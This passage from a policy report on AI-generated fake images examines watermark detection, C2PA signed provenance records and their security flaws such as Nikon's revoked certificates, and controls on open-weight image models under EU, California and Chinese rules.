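Google responds to this kind of criticism by stating the limits openly. On SynthID.com, it tells visitors that SynthID is not a general AI detector, that a missing mark doesn't entirely rule out AI, and that they should gather more than one piece of evidence. Gowal and colleagues likewise write that SynthID alone will not solve misinformation and has to work alongside other tools, such as signed records of origin. Fact-checkers already use the detector this way, and for them a mark can settle a case in seconds. People who check one picture in a hurry are less likely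 to heed the warning.

Companies can reduce the problem by getting more closed services to use the same watermark, so that a single check finds a larger share of fakes. But the most determined forgers would then have more reason to use open-weight models, and they would make a growing share of the fakes that the check misses.

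## Signed records of where a photograph came from

Watermarks identify AI-made pictures, whereas a signed record can authenticate a genuine photograph by showing which camera took it and what editing software later did to it. Fakes then don't need a watermark, because they lack the signed record. Email providers took a similar approach when they began requiring bulk senders to authenticate themselves.

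The standard behind Content Credentials comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which grew out of projects at Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Some AI services also attach Content Credentials to declare that a picture came from AI.

### How a camera signs a picture

Suppose someone photographs a flooded street with a camera that supports the standard. Under the specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the main steps are:

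1. The camera calculates a hash of the picture. A hash function turns any file into a short number, commonly 256 bits long, and the smallest change to the file produces a completely different number.
2. The camera writes a set of statements about the picture. Two are compulsory: the hash and a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited". Others can give the camera model, the time or the place.
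3. The camera hashes each statement, collects these hashes in a document called a claim, and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that it never reveals.
4. The camera adds the statements, the claim, the signature and a certificate to the picture file. The certificate comes from an outside authority, which vouches that the matching public key belongs to a particular product.
5. The viewer's software calculates the hash again, uses the public key to check the signature, and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted authorities.

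If someone alters a single pixel, the picture's hash no longer matches the one recorded in the statements. Updating the recorded hash changes that statement's own hash, which then no longer matches the one in the claim. Updating the claim invalidates the signature, and making a new one requires the private key. The chance that an altered picture has the same 256-bit hash is about one in 10⁷⁷.

Ordinary recompression changes a photograph's hash and so breaks the link between the photograph and its record, though the fingerprints used in reverse image search still match.

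When someone edits the picture, the editing program can add a new record and keep the old one as history. The edited file matches only the new record, so the viewer has to rely on the editing program's account of what changed. Apple (2026) objects to this design because a viewer cannot tell whether a program in the chain has failed.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed the record and that the protected parts of the file have not changed since. Content Credentials do not establish whether the recorded information is true (C2PA, 2025). According to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft report, how much people should believe the content depends on how much they trust the signer.

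A photograph of actors playing injured protesters would still carry a valid signature, and so would a photograph of a screen showing an AI image. Sony tries to catch photographed screens with technology that can check whether the subject was three-dimensional, according to its *Camera Authenticity Solution*. Apple runs a private fraud check on its sensor data, but its technical paper does not specify whether that check looks for photographed screens, as Sam Gregory of the human rights organisation WITNESS points out in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026).

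A genuine signed photograph can also circulate with a false caption. Its record may help, because a timestamp earlier than the supposed event disproves the caption without a search for older copies.

### Cameras and phones that sign

Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to attach Content Credentials, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Sony opened its Camera Verify service to individual photographers in December 2026, but they need a paid licence, as Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*. The service covers only still pictures. Google's Pixel 10 phones, on sale since August 2025, sign photographs from their camera app by default.

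Apple built its own system for the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. In a special mode, the image sensor signs the raw data before any other part of the phone can alter it. The phone also collects a timestamp from Apple about every 15 minutes, and another after each photograph. If the timestamps before and after a photograph are 14:00 and 14:09, the owner can prove that it was taken between those times. If the phone had been offline for two days, the owner could prove only that the photograph was taken during that period.

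If the owner wants a viewable version, Apple's servers check the signatures, apply minimal processing and sign the result. The owner can still edit the normal photograph, and anyone with both versions can compare them. According to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026), people have to switch this mode on, it was not available in China at launch, and iPhones in the EU could display such images but not take them.

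Viewers can read Content Credentials by uploading a file to a checking website. Google's image search can show some of the information in its "About this image" panel, and YouTube puts a "captured with a camera" notice on some videos. Browser makers have started to add their own checks.

### What survives posting

A screenshot removes the record, and so do most uploads. C2PA acknowledges that social networks routinely lose records when they resize pictures.

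The best published audits come from Indicator, a publication about online deception. In autumn 2025 it uploaded 516 posts with AI images and videos to Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, platforms that had all promised to label such material. They labelled only 169 of the posts, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%.

Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the items Indicator posted, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 items, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved.

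The generators were part of the problem. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee but did not seem to attach Content Credentials to pictures from its meta.ai site. OpenAI's pictures and videos all got labels on LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry.

These audits measured labels on AI material, so they do not show how often a camera's signature survives. A platform may also read a record without displaying it, or label a picture because of another clue. For example, PPC Land reports that YouTube automatically labels material if it finds either Content Credentials or a SynthID watermark, and does not let the uploader change the label.

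C2PA's remedy is to store a copy of the record online and hide a watermark in the photograph that points to it. The watermark identifies the record and does not indicate that the photograph is AI-generated. If the photograph has no watermark, software can look for the record with a fingerprint, as in reverse image search. C2PA recommends that a person review fingerprint matches. Both methods require somebody to run the store and the platform or viewer to check it.

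### Nikon withdraws its certificates

On 27 August 2025, Nikon (2025) announced an update that let its Z6III camera sign photographs. A week later, the photographer Adam Horshack, writing as "snapsy" in the forum thread *Z6III Firmware 2.00 now available* (2025), reported that the camera could attach credentials to photographs it had not taken. The next day, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) publicized the flaw. Horshack later used a Z6III to sign an AI image.

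Nikon suspended the service on 5 September. About two weeks later it told registered users that it would issue no new certificates and would revoke all existing ones. It apologised and said the service would return once it had fixed the flaw, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

Revoking everything also left honest photographers without proof of where their pictures came from. C2PA allows an issuer to revoke only the signatures made after a certain time, which would help if a thief had stolen a key on a known date. Nikon's flaw had been there from the first day, so there was no earlier period whose signatures could be trusted.

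Revocation also works only if checking software looks it up. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) made this point in its title, and heise online's *Photo news* reported that other checking sites were still accepting the false pictures. The standard makes the lookup optional, partly because asking an issuer about a certificate can reveal who is checking which picture.

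The problem remained in April 2026, when Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues published *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, an independent security study of the standard. According to the study, Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but Adobe's checker still labeled the signature on Horshack's AI image valid. Another checker, Verifieddit, labeled it invalid, and neither reported the revocation. Golaszewski and colleagues recommend that checkers download lists of revoked certificates, which the standard forbids, because this would protect privacy better than asking about one certificate at a time.

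They also found that an attacker could replace the time-stamp on a signed picture without breaking the signature. In photographs from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, the location was outside the protected part of the file, so they could change it, and a checker displayed the false location. A signed picture from an Arizona government pilot program passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. They advise against relying on the standard yet for journalism or legal evidence.

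C2PA distinguishes its specification from the products that implement it, and runs a programme to certify those products. It also says that time-stamps can keep a signature valid after the certificate expires. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that the specification itself has flaws, and that certification relies largely on companies' own reports. They note that version 2.3 of the standard, from January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporated some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns.

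A high security rating doesn't rule out forgery either. The Pixel's camera app had C2PA's highest rating, but in August 2026 Buchanan published an AI picture with a valid signature that identified it as an unedited Pixel photograph (*C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*).

### Witnesses who must stay anonymous

Someone who films police violence may want people to believe the footage without learning who shot it. Signing certificates make this difficult. Paquin (2026) explains in *Privacy for C2PA signers* that the issuer can always recognise a certificate it gave to a particular device. If the device reuses its certificate, anyone can also see that two pictures came from the same source. Google gives the Pixel 10 a new certificate for each picture, which prevents outsiders from linking the pictures but doesn't stop the issuer from tracing each one.

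C2PA's principles, as presented by WITNESS, bar the standard from requiring anyone's identity. They also require that people can remove sensitive details before sharing a picture, as long as later viewers can tell that something is missing. Since version 2.0, the signer has been hardware or software rather than a person, and anyone who adds an identity may use a pseudonym.

World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* finds these protections incomplete. Users can't remove every type of statement, and companies that build products on the standard might not follow its privacy guidance. The standard also has no power over governments. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* lists the risk that a country might use the system to force journalists to identify themselves.

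Paquin has built prototypes that address the issuer's power. One uses a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The picture's record would prove that it was signed with a certificate from a trusted issuer, without showing which certificate. Existing checkers would need changes to read such records.

Apple instead gives every developed picture the same signature, so an outsider can't tell whether two came from one phone. Gregory welcomes this separation of trust from identity. Some developers object that the anonymity depends on Apple's cloud, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026).

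### Who decides which signatures count

Anyone can create a key and sign a picture, but checking software trusts the signature only if the certificate leads back to an issuer on an approved list. This gives the people who manage the list, and the companies that can meet its conditions, a say in whose photographs look credible. C2PA froze its provisional list on 1 January 2026. Companies now join the official list through the certification programme, where they must sign a legal agreement with C2PA and provide evidence that they meet its rules.

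C2PA answers that the programme is open to all and that its specification and rules are public. An independent maker of camera software can apply, though the paperwork and security requirements are harder for a volunteer project to meet than for Sony, which co-chairs C2PA's steering committee. C2PA's own list of possible harms includes shutting out creators who have no suitable certificate.

Apple's system concentrates control further, because Apple makes the sensor, certifies its key, processes the picture, signs the result and can revoke all the images from a sensor it suspects. One company can react to a flaw faster than a coalition can, as Nikon's case suggests, but photographers have nobody else to turn to if Apple makes a mistake.

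### What open-weight generators change

Better generators don't help anyone calculate a signature without the private key. Running the checking software privately doesn't help either, because failed attempts bring a forger no closer to the key, however many there are. Forging a record requires finding a flaw in a camera, a phone or the checking software, and those flaws exist whether or not anyone publishes model weights. Better generators do help someone who photographs a generated image on a screen, because a more convincing image makes a more convincing signed photograph.

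A forger can also leave the fake unsigned. How suspicious that looks depends on how many genuine photographs carry records. Let q be the share of genuine photographs that reach the viewer with a readable record, and suppose no fakes have one. A missing record then multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by 1/(1 − q). The table assumes that the picture was equally likely to be real or fake before the check.

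| Genuine photographs with a readable record | Chance that a picture without one is fake | Genuine photographs without one, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 9,900 |
| 50% | 67% | 5,000 |
| 90% | 91% | 1,000 |
| 99% | 99% | 100 |

If only 1% of photographs reach viewers with a signed record intact, a viewer can learn almost nothing from a missing one. Reaching 90% is difficult because the share of photographs that are signed and the share of signatures that survive posting would both have to be about 95%. If both were 70%, only 49% of photographs would reach viewers with a signature.

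The average also hides differences between people. If nine in ten owners of new phones sign their pictures and owners of old phones can't, a missing record is no evidence that a picture from an old phone is fake, yet a viewer who follows the general rule would presume it is. People in poorer countries and war zones may be the most likely to suffer from this. Paquin expects platforms eventually to favour signed material, much as browsers came to favour websites with secure connections. Website owners could add security to an existing site, but nobody can go back and sign a photograph from 2015 at the moment of capture.

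A signed record can be useful long before most genuine photographs carry one. Suppose only 5% of genuine photographs carry a record and one fake in 1,000 carries a forged one. A valid record then multiplies the odds that a picture is genuine by 0.05/0.001, or 50. A newspaper can therefore benefit from giving its photographers signing cameras even if few other people use them. A photographer can also answer a false claim that a picture was made with AI, such as the one about the crowd that met Kamala Harris in Detroit, by producing the signed original.

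## Controls on releasing and hosting open-weight models

A forger who runs an image generator at home can publish a fake that has neither a watermark nor a signed record. Developers, websites and governments can try to act before anyone makes the fake by controlling what a model learns, whether its developer publishes the weights, and who distributes them.

### Where control can act

| Control | What it can still do after people have copied the weights |
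|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | The copies lack what the developer left out, until somebody trains them further |
| Testing before release | The results can warn people who build detectors |
| Staging or withholding a release | The developer can hold back the next version |
| Licences | The developer can sue known users and ask websites to remove copies |
| Duties on hosting sites | Sites can make copies harder to find, but can't reach private computers |
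| Duties on payment firms and apps | They can cut off anyone who sells models, images or access |
| Penalties for use | Courts can punish a user however the picture was made, if police can identify that person |

Filtering works best for narrow categories, such as sexual images. It does little against invented news pictures, because blocking the subjects they show, such as crowds, floods and police officers, would make a generator much less useful.

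Users may also stay with an older model. In 2022 Stability AI removed most sexual images from the training data of Stable Diffusion 2.0, but many users disliked the result and kept using version 1.5. In August 2024 Runway, which had published version 1.5, deleted its page on Hugging Face, but other people put copies online. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that version 1.5 was later downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, compared with 1.1 million for FLUX.1 [dev], a newer and much better model.

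Testing before release could help the people who check pictures, if developers shared the results. Wang and colleagues' detector became much better at recognising a new generator after only ten sample images. A month before publishing the weights, a developer could send detector companies a few thousand images. These images would not cover versions that users train afterwards.

A licence gives a developer some control over businesses, which can be found and have reputations to protect, but little over anonymous forgers. Some licences give up even the control over businesses. For example, Alibaba released its Wan 2.2 video model under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits almost any use and that the developer cannot revoke for people who follow its terms.

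### Models made to depict real people

Most image models trained to depict one particular person are small add-ons made by a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A generator stores much of what it has learned in large tables of numbers. LoRA leaves such a table W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller tables:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. An add-on therefore takes little computing power to train and is quick to upload again if a website deletes it. According to Hawkins and colleagues, some uploaders needed as few as 20 pictures of a person, and one tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes.

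Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute found that by the end of 2024, Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, had 34,439 models that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". People had downloaded them 14.9 million times. Not all of them depicted celebrities, and one person labelled that way had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women. Many had tags or descriptions that suggested sexual use, which Civitai's rules forbade for real people.

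Relatively few people supplied these models. Of the 2,804 users who had uploaded them, 1,407 had uploaded more than one, and this group accounted for 96% of the total. A single user had uploaded 975. Banning repeat uploaders could therefore have removed most of the supply. Demand was more spread out. The 100 most popular models accounted for about 1.4 million downloads, a tenth of the total, so removing only those models would have left most downloads unaffected.

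Hawkins and colleagues also examined 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, the family that includes FLUX.1, on Civitai and Hugging Face. On Civitai, 18% of the variants depicted real people, compared with 4% on Hugging Face. Hugging Face banned content published without the consent of the people shown, while Civitai banned only sexual or suggestive portrayals of real people. The stricter rule may explain part of the difference, but the sites also attract different users. Hugging Face still had almost 200 such models, which suggests it mostly waited for complaints before acting.

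In 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Tensor.Art, a similar site, followed with restrictions it called temporary, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

Payment firms had succeeded against spammers because spammers wanted money. Most people who uploaded models of real people to Civitai did not seem to be after money, as tips for all 34,439 of these models came to about $1,500, or four cents a model. Payment firms could still put pressure on the site itself, because Civitai sells its users a virtual currency. They can also restrict more than the law does. Tensor.Art's restrictions, for example, covered pornography in general, including material that harmed nobody.

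Some of the banned models soon reappeared. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, about 15% of the number in the Oxford count. An archive of Civitai's old pages linked to the copies. The ban was still a setback for casual users, who lost a site with searchable tags and example pictures. Anyone who had already downloaded a model could keep using it.

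Civitai's experience suggests that a site can do more to keep out harmful models when it checks uploads itself. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to make sexual images of children, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site for making photorealistic pictures of minors.

### Alibaba's video models

Alibaba published four Wan2.1 video models in February 2025 and an editing model in May. People had downloaded them more than 5.4 million times by July, when the company released Wan2.2, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Releases Wan2.2 to Uplift Cinematic Video Production*.

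The next version, Wan2.5, was closed. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Wan2.5-Preview lets users turn photos and text prompts into videos* reports that Alibaba offered it by subscription and did not answer requests to release the code. Atlas Cloud (2026), a company that sells access to AI models, checked Alibaba's official Wan pages on Hugging Face and GitHub on 20 August 2026 and found 33 collections of files, none with a version number above 2.2. Alibaba had released versions 2.5, 2.6, 2.7 and 3.0 without weights.

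Alibaba has continued to release some related models. *Wan 3.0 Ecosystem Signals*, a post on Hugging Face, lists a July 2026 model that makes dance videos to music, but it is built on an earlier open Wan model.

None of these accounts gives Alibaba's own reason for the change. The newsletter AI Central describes it as part of a wider shift that began in September 2025, when Alibaba launched a major language model, Qwen3-Max, without open weights. Alibaba has said that it will keep releasing open models in "developer-friendly sizes", which is consistent with wanting to charge for its best models while still attracting programmers. There is no sign that concern about fakes played a part, and Alibaba published the weights of an image generator, Qwen-Image-2.1, in September 2026.

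Because Alibaba withheld its newer Wan models, anyone who wanted to run a main Wan model at home in August 2026 had to use Wan2.2, which was almost 13 months old. But Alibaba could not take back that model, and other companies were still publishing strong video models.

One company's decision to withhold a model matters less as more companies become able to publish a good one. Suppose ten developers have models of similar quality and each independently has a 90% chance of withholding its own. The chance that all ten do so is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. One release is enough to give forgers the capability, so voluntary restraint would fail about 65% of the time.

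### The EU's marking rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers, who offer a generative AI system under their own name, to put machine-readable marks in its output and give people a way to check for them. Generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Deployers, who use AI systems professionally, must tell viewers when a picture is a deepfake. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

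An open-source licence does not exempt a generator from Article 50, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). But the rules apply to systems, and a model by itself is not a system. The duties therefore depend on how somebody uses the weights:

- A company that publishes only a model's weights has no duty to mark its pictures, although the Commission encourages it to build in a way of doing so.
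- A company that builds an image website on those weights is a provider and must mark every picture.
- If another company trains that system further and offers it under its own name, it becomes the provider of a new system.
- An advertising agency that uses the website to make a deepfake must label it.
- A person who makes a deepfake in a personal capacity and posts it on social media has no duty to label it.

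The boundary between a model and a system may cause disputes. If someone published weights together with a ready-to-use program for generating images, a court might treat the package as a system. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

A forger would probably ignore the rules. Forgers who work for a company or a political organisation have a duty to label deepfakes, but an authority must find out who made the picture before it can enforce that duty. This is hard when the generator ran on a private computer and kept no record that others can see.

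To help companies comply, the EU also published a voluntary code of practice in June 2026. Its first draft suggested that developers of open-weight models build marks into the weights during training, according to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Cooley. Some people involved in the drafting wanted to drop this measure. The human rights organisation WITNESS urged them to keep it in its *Input to the Second Draft of the Code of Practice* (2026). It proposed that developers add the mark during training, that people who fine-tune the model preserve it where they can, and that hosting sites make sure the models they distribute retain a mark or receive one.

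WITNESS's plan would cover people who use a model unmodified, but it would not stop someone from deliberately training the mark out of the weights, as researchers have already done with one such watermark. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, developers who publish only models remain outside Article 50 of the EU AI Act, and the code adds no duties beyond the Act. Any marking in the weights is therefore voluntary for them.

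By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the part of the code on marking, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, according to the European Commission's *Strong backing for the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026). Most of the well-known makers of open-weight image models have not signed. Alibaba, Tencent, Stability AI, Hugging Face and Civitai are not on the list. Companies can comply with the law in other ways, so a missing signature does not show that a company is breaking it.

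### California's duty on hosting sites

California's rules come closer to regulating open weights directly. The *California AI Transparency Act* (SB 942, 2024) applies to anyone who makes a generative AI system that has more than a million monthly visitors or users and is open to the public in the state. The maker must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio the system generates and offer a free tool to detect it. If the maker licenses the system to others, the contract must require them to preserve its ability to add the disclosure. If the maker learns that a licensee has removed that ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The maker of a closed service can enforce this by cutting off access, but a licensee of an open-weight model still has the weights after losing the legal right to use them.

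*California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) moved the start of these duties to 2 August 2026. It also bars websites that offer source code or model weights for download from knowingly making available, from 1 January 2027, a generative AI system that does not place the required disclosures in its output. Neither the EU nor China has an equivalent rule specifically for model-sharing sites.

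How much this changes will depend on points that the text leaves open:

- A site breaks the rule only if it acts knowingly. Hugging Face had more than 50,000 text-to-image models when Hawkins and colleagues wrote, and a site that never tests its models may be able to say that it did not know.
- The disclosure requirements apply to makers with more than a million monthly users. It is unclear whether a site must also remove an unmarked model from a hobbyist, who has no duty to mark anything.
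- FLUX.2 [dev] comes with separate watermark code that users can leave out. A court would have to decide whether such a generator "places" disclosures.

The civil penalty is $5,000 per violation. For makers of AI systems, large online platforms and camera makers, each day counts as a separate violation, so a 30-day breach could cost $150,000. The law does not include hosting sites in this daily rule. If each unmarked model counted as one violation, a site that knowingly offered 100 of them would owe $500,000, regardless of how long they stayed up.

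AB 853 also supports signed records of a picture's origin. From January 2027, large social networks, file-sharing sites, search engines and mass messaging services must show users any such records that come with a picture, and may not knowingly strip them if keeping them is technically feasible. Cameras and phones first produced for sale in California from 2028 must record a picture's origin by default. If both rules work, a missing record will be a stronger sign that a picture is fake.

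### China's rules and laws against harmful use

China's labelling measures, which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with three other agencies, took effect on 1 September 2025. Companies that offer AI services to the public must put a visible label on pictures that could confuse people and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Social networks must look for the hidden label and tell users if a picture is AI-made or suspected to be. App stores must check whether apps that generate content also label it.

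The measures contain no separate duty for people who publish model weights, but they also apply to people who post pictures. Users must declare and label AI-made content, and nobody may maliciously remove, alter or hide a label. On paper, this covers a picture made by a model running on a home computer, which the EU exempts as personal use. In practice, a platform has to recognise such a picture without any label from the generator, so it depends on the same pixel detectors as everyone else.

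The table shows who has a duty under each set of rules in December 2026.

| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that publishes only weights | None | Depends on whether it counts as the maker of a system with over a million users | No separate duty |
| Company that offers a generator to the public | Must mark | Must mark if it has over a million monthly users | Must mark |
| Site that hosts models | None under Article 50 | From January 2027, may not knowingly offer unmarked systems | No separate duty |
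| Private person who posts a fake | None for personal use | None | Must declare and label it |

Other laws punish harmful uses, whichever generator made the picture. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-made ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes further and makes it an offence to create such an image of an adult. These laws remain useful after a model's weights have spread because they don't depend on controlling the model, but enforcing them requires someone to find the picture and trace it to a person.

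### The case for controlling releases

The main argument for release controls is that open weights weaken watermark detection, the most reliable way to identify AI pictures. Closed services are now adding watermarks under legal pressure in the EU, California and China, which gives forgers more reason to use open models. WITNESS made this argument about the EU's draft code, writing that individuals who use open weights informally, including those who deliberately spread disinformation, have no duty at any point.

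Publishing a model's weights is also permanent. In January 2026 many people used Grok, a closed service, to make sexualised pictures of real people, and its owner restricted the feature within weeks. Civitai, by contrast, could only remove its own copies of models. A developer that is unsure how much harm a model will do therefore has a reason to wait for better evidence, since it can still publish later.

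Controls could be worthwhile even if they don't stop every forger. Many forgers have little skill or patience and might turn to a service that marks its images, which makes fakes easier to debunk. Even a partial control could therefore leave fact-checkers with fewer unmarked pictures.

### The case for requiring evidence of added harm

The opposing argument begins with a different comparison. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the harm people do with open models is the wrong measure. What matters is marginal risk, the harm that open models add to what people could already do with closed models and older tools. They proposed that anyone who claims such a risk should answer six questions:

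1. What is the threat, and who would carry it out?
2. How large is the risk without open models?
3. Which defences already exist?
4. What evidence shows that open models add to the risk?
5. How easily can people defend themselves against the added risk?
6. Which assumptions and uncertainties does the answer depend on?

One assessment applied a set of questions to studies of several kinds of misuse and found the research too incomplete to show how much risk open models add.

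For fake news pictures, the second question is the hardest one for supporters of controls to answer. Without an open model, a forger can still use a closed service that adds no readable mark, or put a false caption on an old photograph, which was still the most common kind of image deception at the end of 2023. A new open model adds little harm if the forger would have deceived the same people anyway.

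The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, reached a similar position in July 2024. It advised the government not to restrict the publication of model weights at that time, but to collect evidence on risks, compare open models with closed ones and be ready to act if the evidence changed. Its report was mainly about large general-purpose models rather than image generators, though it also discussed sexual deepfakes.

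Developers of open models also point to what people would lose under controls. People can run an open model without sending private pictures to a company, adapt it to their own language or style, and keep using it if the company closes. Researchers need weights to study how generators work, and the best detectors were trained on images from thousands of open models. Strict controls would let a handful of companies decide how people can use and study generators, and would affect law-abiding users first.

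Data from Civitai are relevant to the claim that a new model adds little because older ones remain available. Uploads of models depicting real people jumped in August 2024, when FLUX.1 came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. That month, 44% of the new LoRA add-ons for Flux on the site depicted real people. In the smaller sample that Hawkins and colleagues examined closely, Flux variants depicting real people had 722,000 downloads in under five months, nearly as many as the 759,000 for Stable Diffusion variants over about two years.

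That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of Flux, because the researchers found the variants by searching model titles for the names of the two families, and uploaders may have left out "Stable Diffusion" when it was the usual choice. Downloads also don't measure how many pictures people made or shared. Even so, many users evidently didn't think the older models were good enough, which is evidence of added harm from sexual images and other pictures of real people. It isn't evidence of added harm from political fakes, because a forger usually needs one convincing picture and can choose among many tools.

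The two sides also disagree about who should provide evidence. Supporters of controls want developers to show that a release is safe, because developers cannot undo it. Opponents want governments to show that a release is harmful, because a ban would certainly hurt people who use open models well. More data would narrow the disagreement but would not settle whether it is worse to allow a harmful release or to block a safe one.

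### How many fakes come from open models?

Controls on open models would achieve little for now if forgers rarely use them. Several well-known fakes of 2026 came from closed services, including the pictures of Mitch McConnell in hospital and Shabana Mahmood in a keffiyeh. But fact-checkers traced those two by their watermarks. Fakes from open models are harder to trace, so news reports about them are less likely to include the name of the generator.

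Full Fact and ImageWhisperer, whose counts are described earlier, recorded how many false claims involved AI but not which generator made each picture. Civitai's download figures show demand for open models that make pictures of real people, but they don't show what share of the pictures in circulation came from those models.

Fact-checkers could put an upper limit on the share of AI fakes made with open models without tracing every picture. Suppose they collect 1,000 fakes, chosen without regard to how they were exposed, and find a readable watermark in 300. If tests show that watermarks survive in 80% of pictures from services that add them, about 375 of the fakes came from those services. The other 625 came from open models or from closed services that don't add a readable watermark. Open models made at most 62.5% of the sample, and possibly far less.

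Closed services could narrow that range by searching their own records. A company that stores fingerprints of its output, as Gowal and colleagues suggest, could check whether it had made any of the remaining pictures. If companies identified another 400 as their own, no more than 225 could have come from open models. The estimate would still be uncertain, because editing can defeat fingerprints as well as watermarks. Companies would also have a reason not to search thoroughly for fakes that might embarrass them.

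The sample would have to be representative, which is difficult because fact-checkers find many AI images through their watermarks. A better sample would be fakes that fact-checkers exposed by other means, such as a witness, the original photograph or a visit to the scene. It would still miss fakes that nobody had exposed, and the share might be quite different among those.

A low share today could also rise. As more closed services mark their images, some forgers will switch to open models, and others will look for closed services that ignore the rules. Repeating the count every few months would show whether this was happening and how fast.
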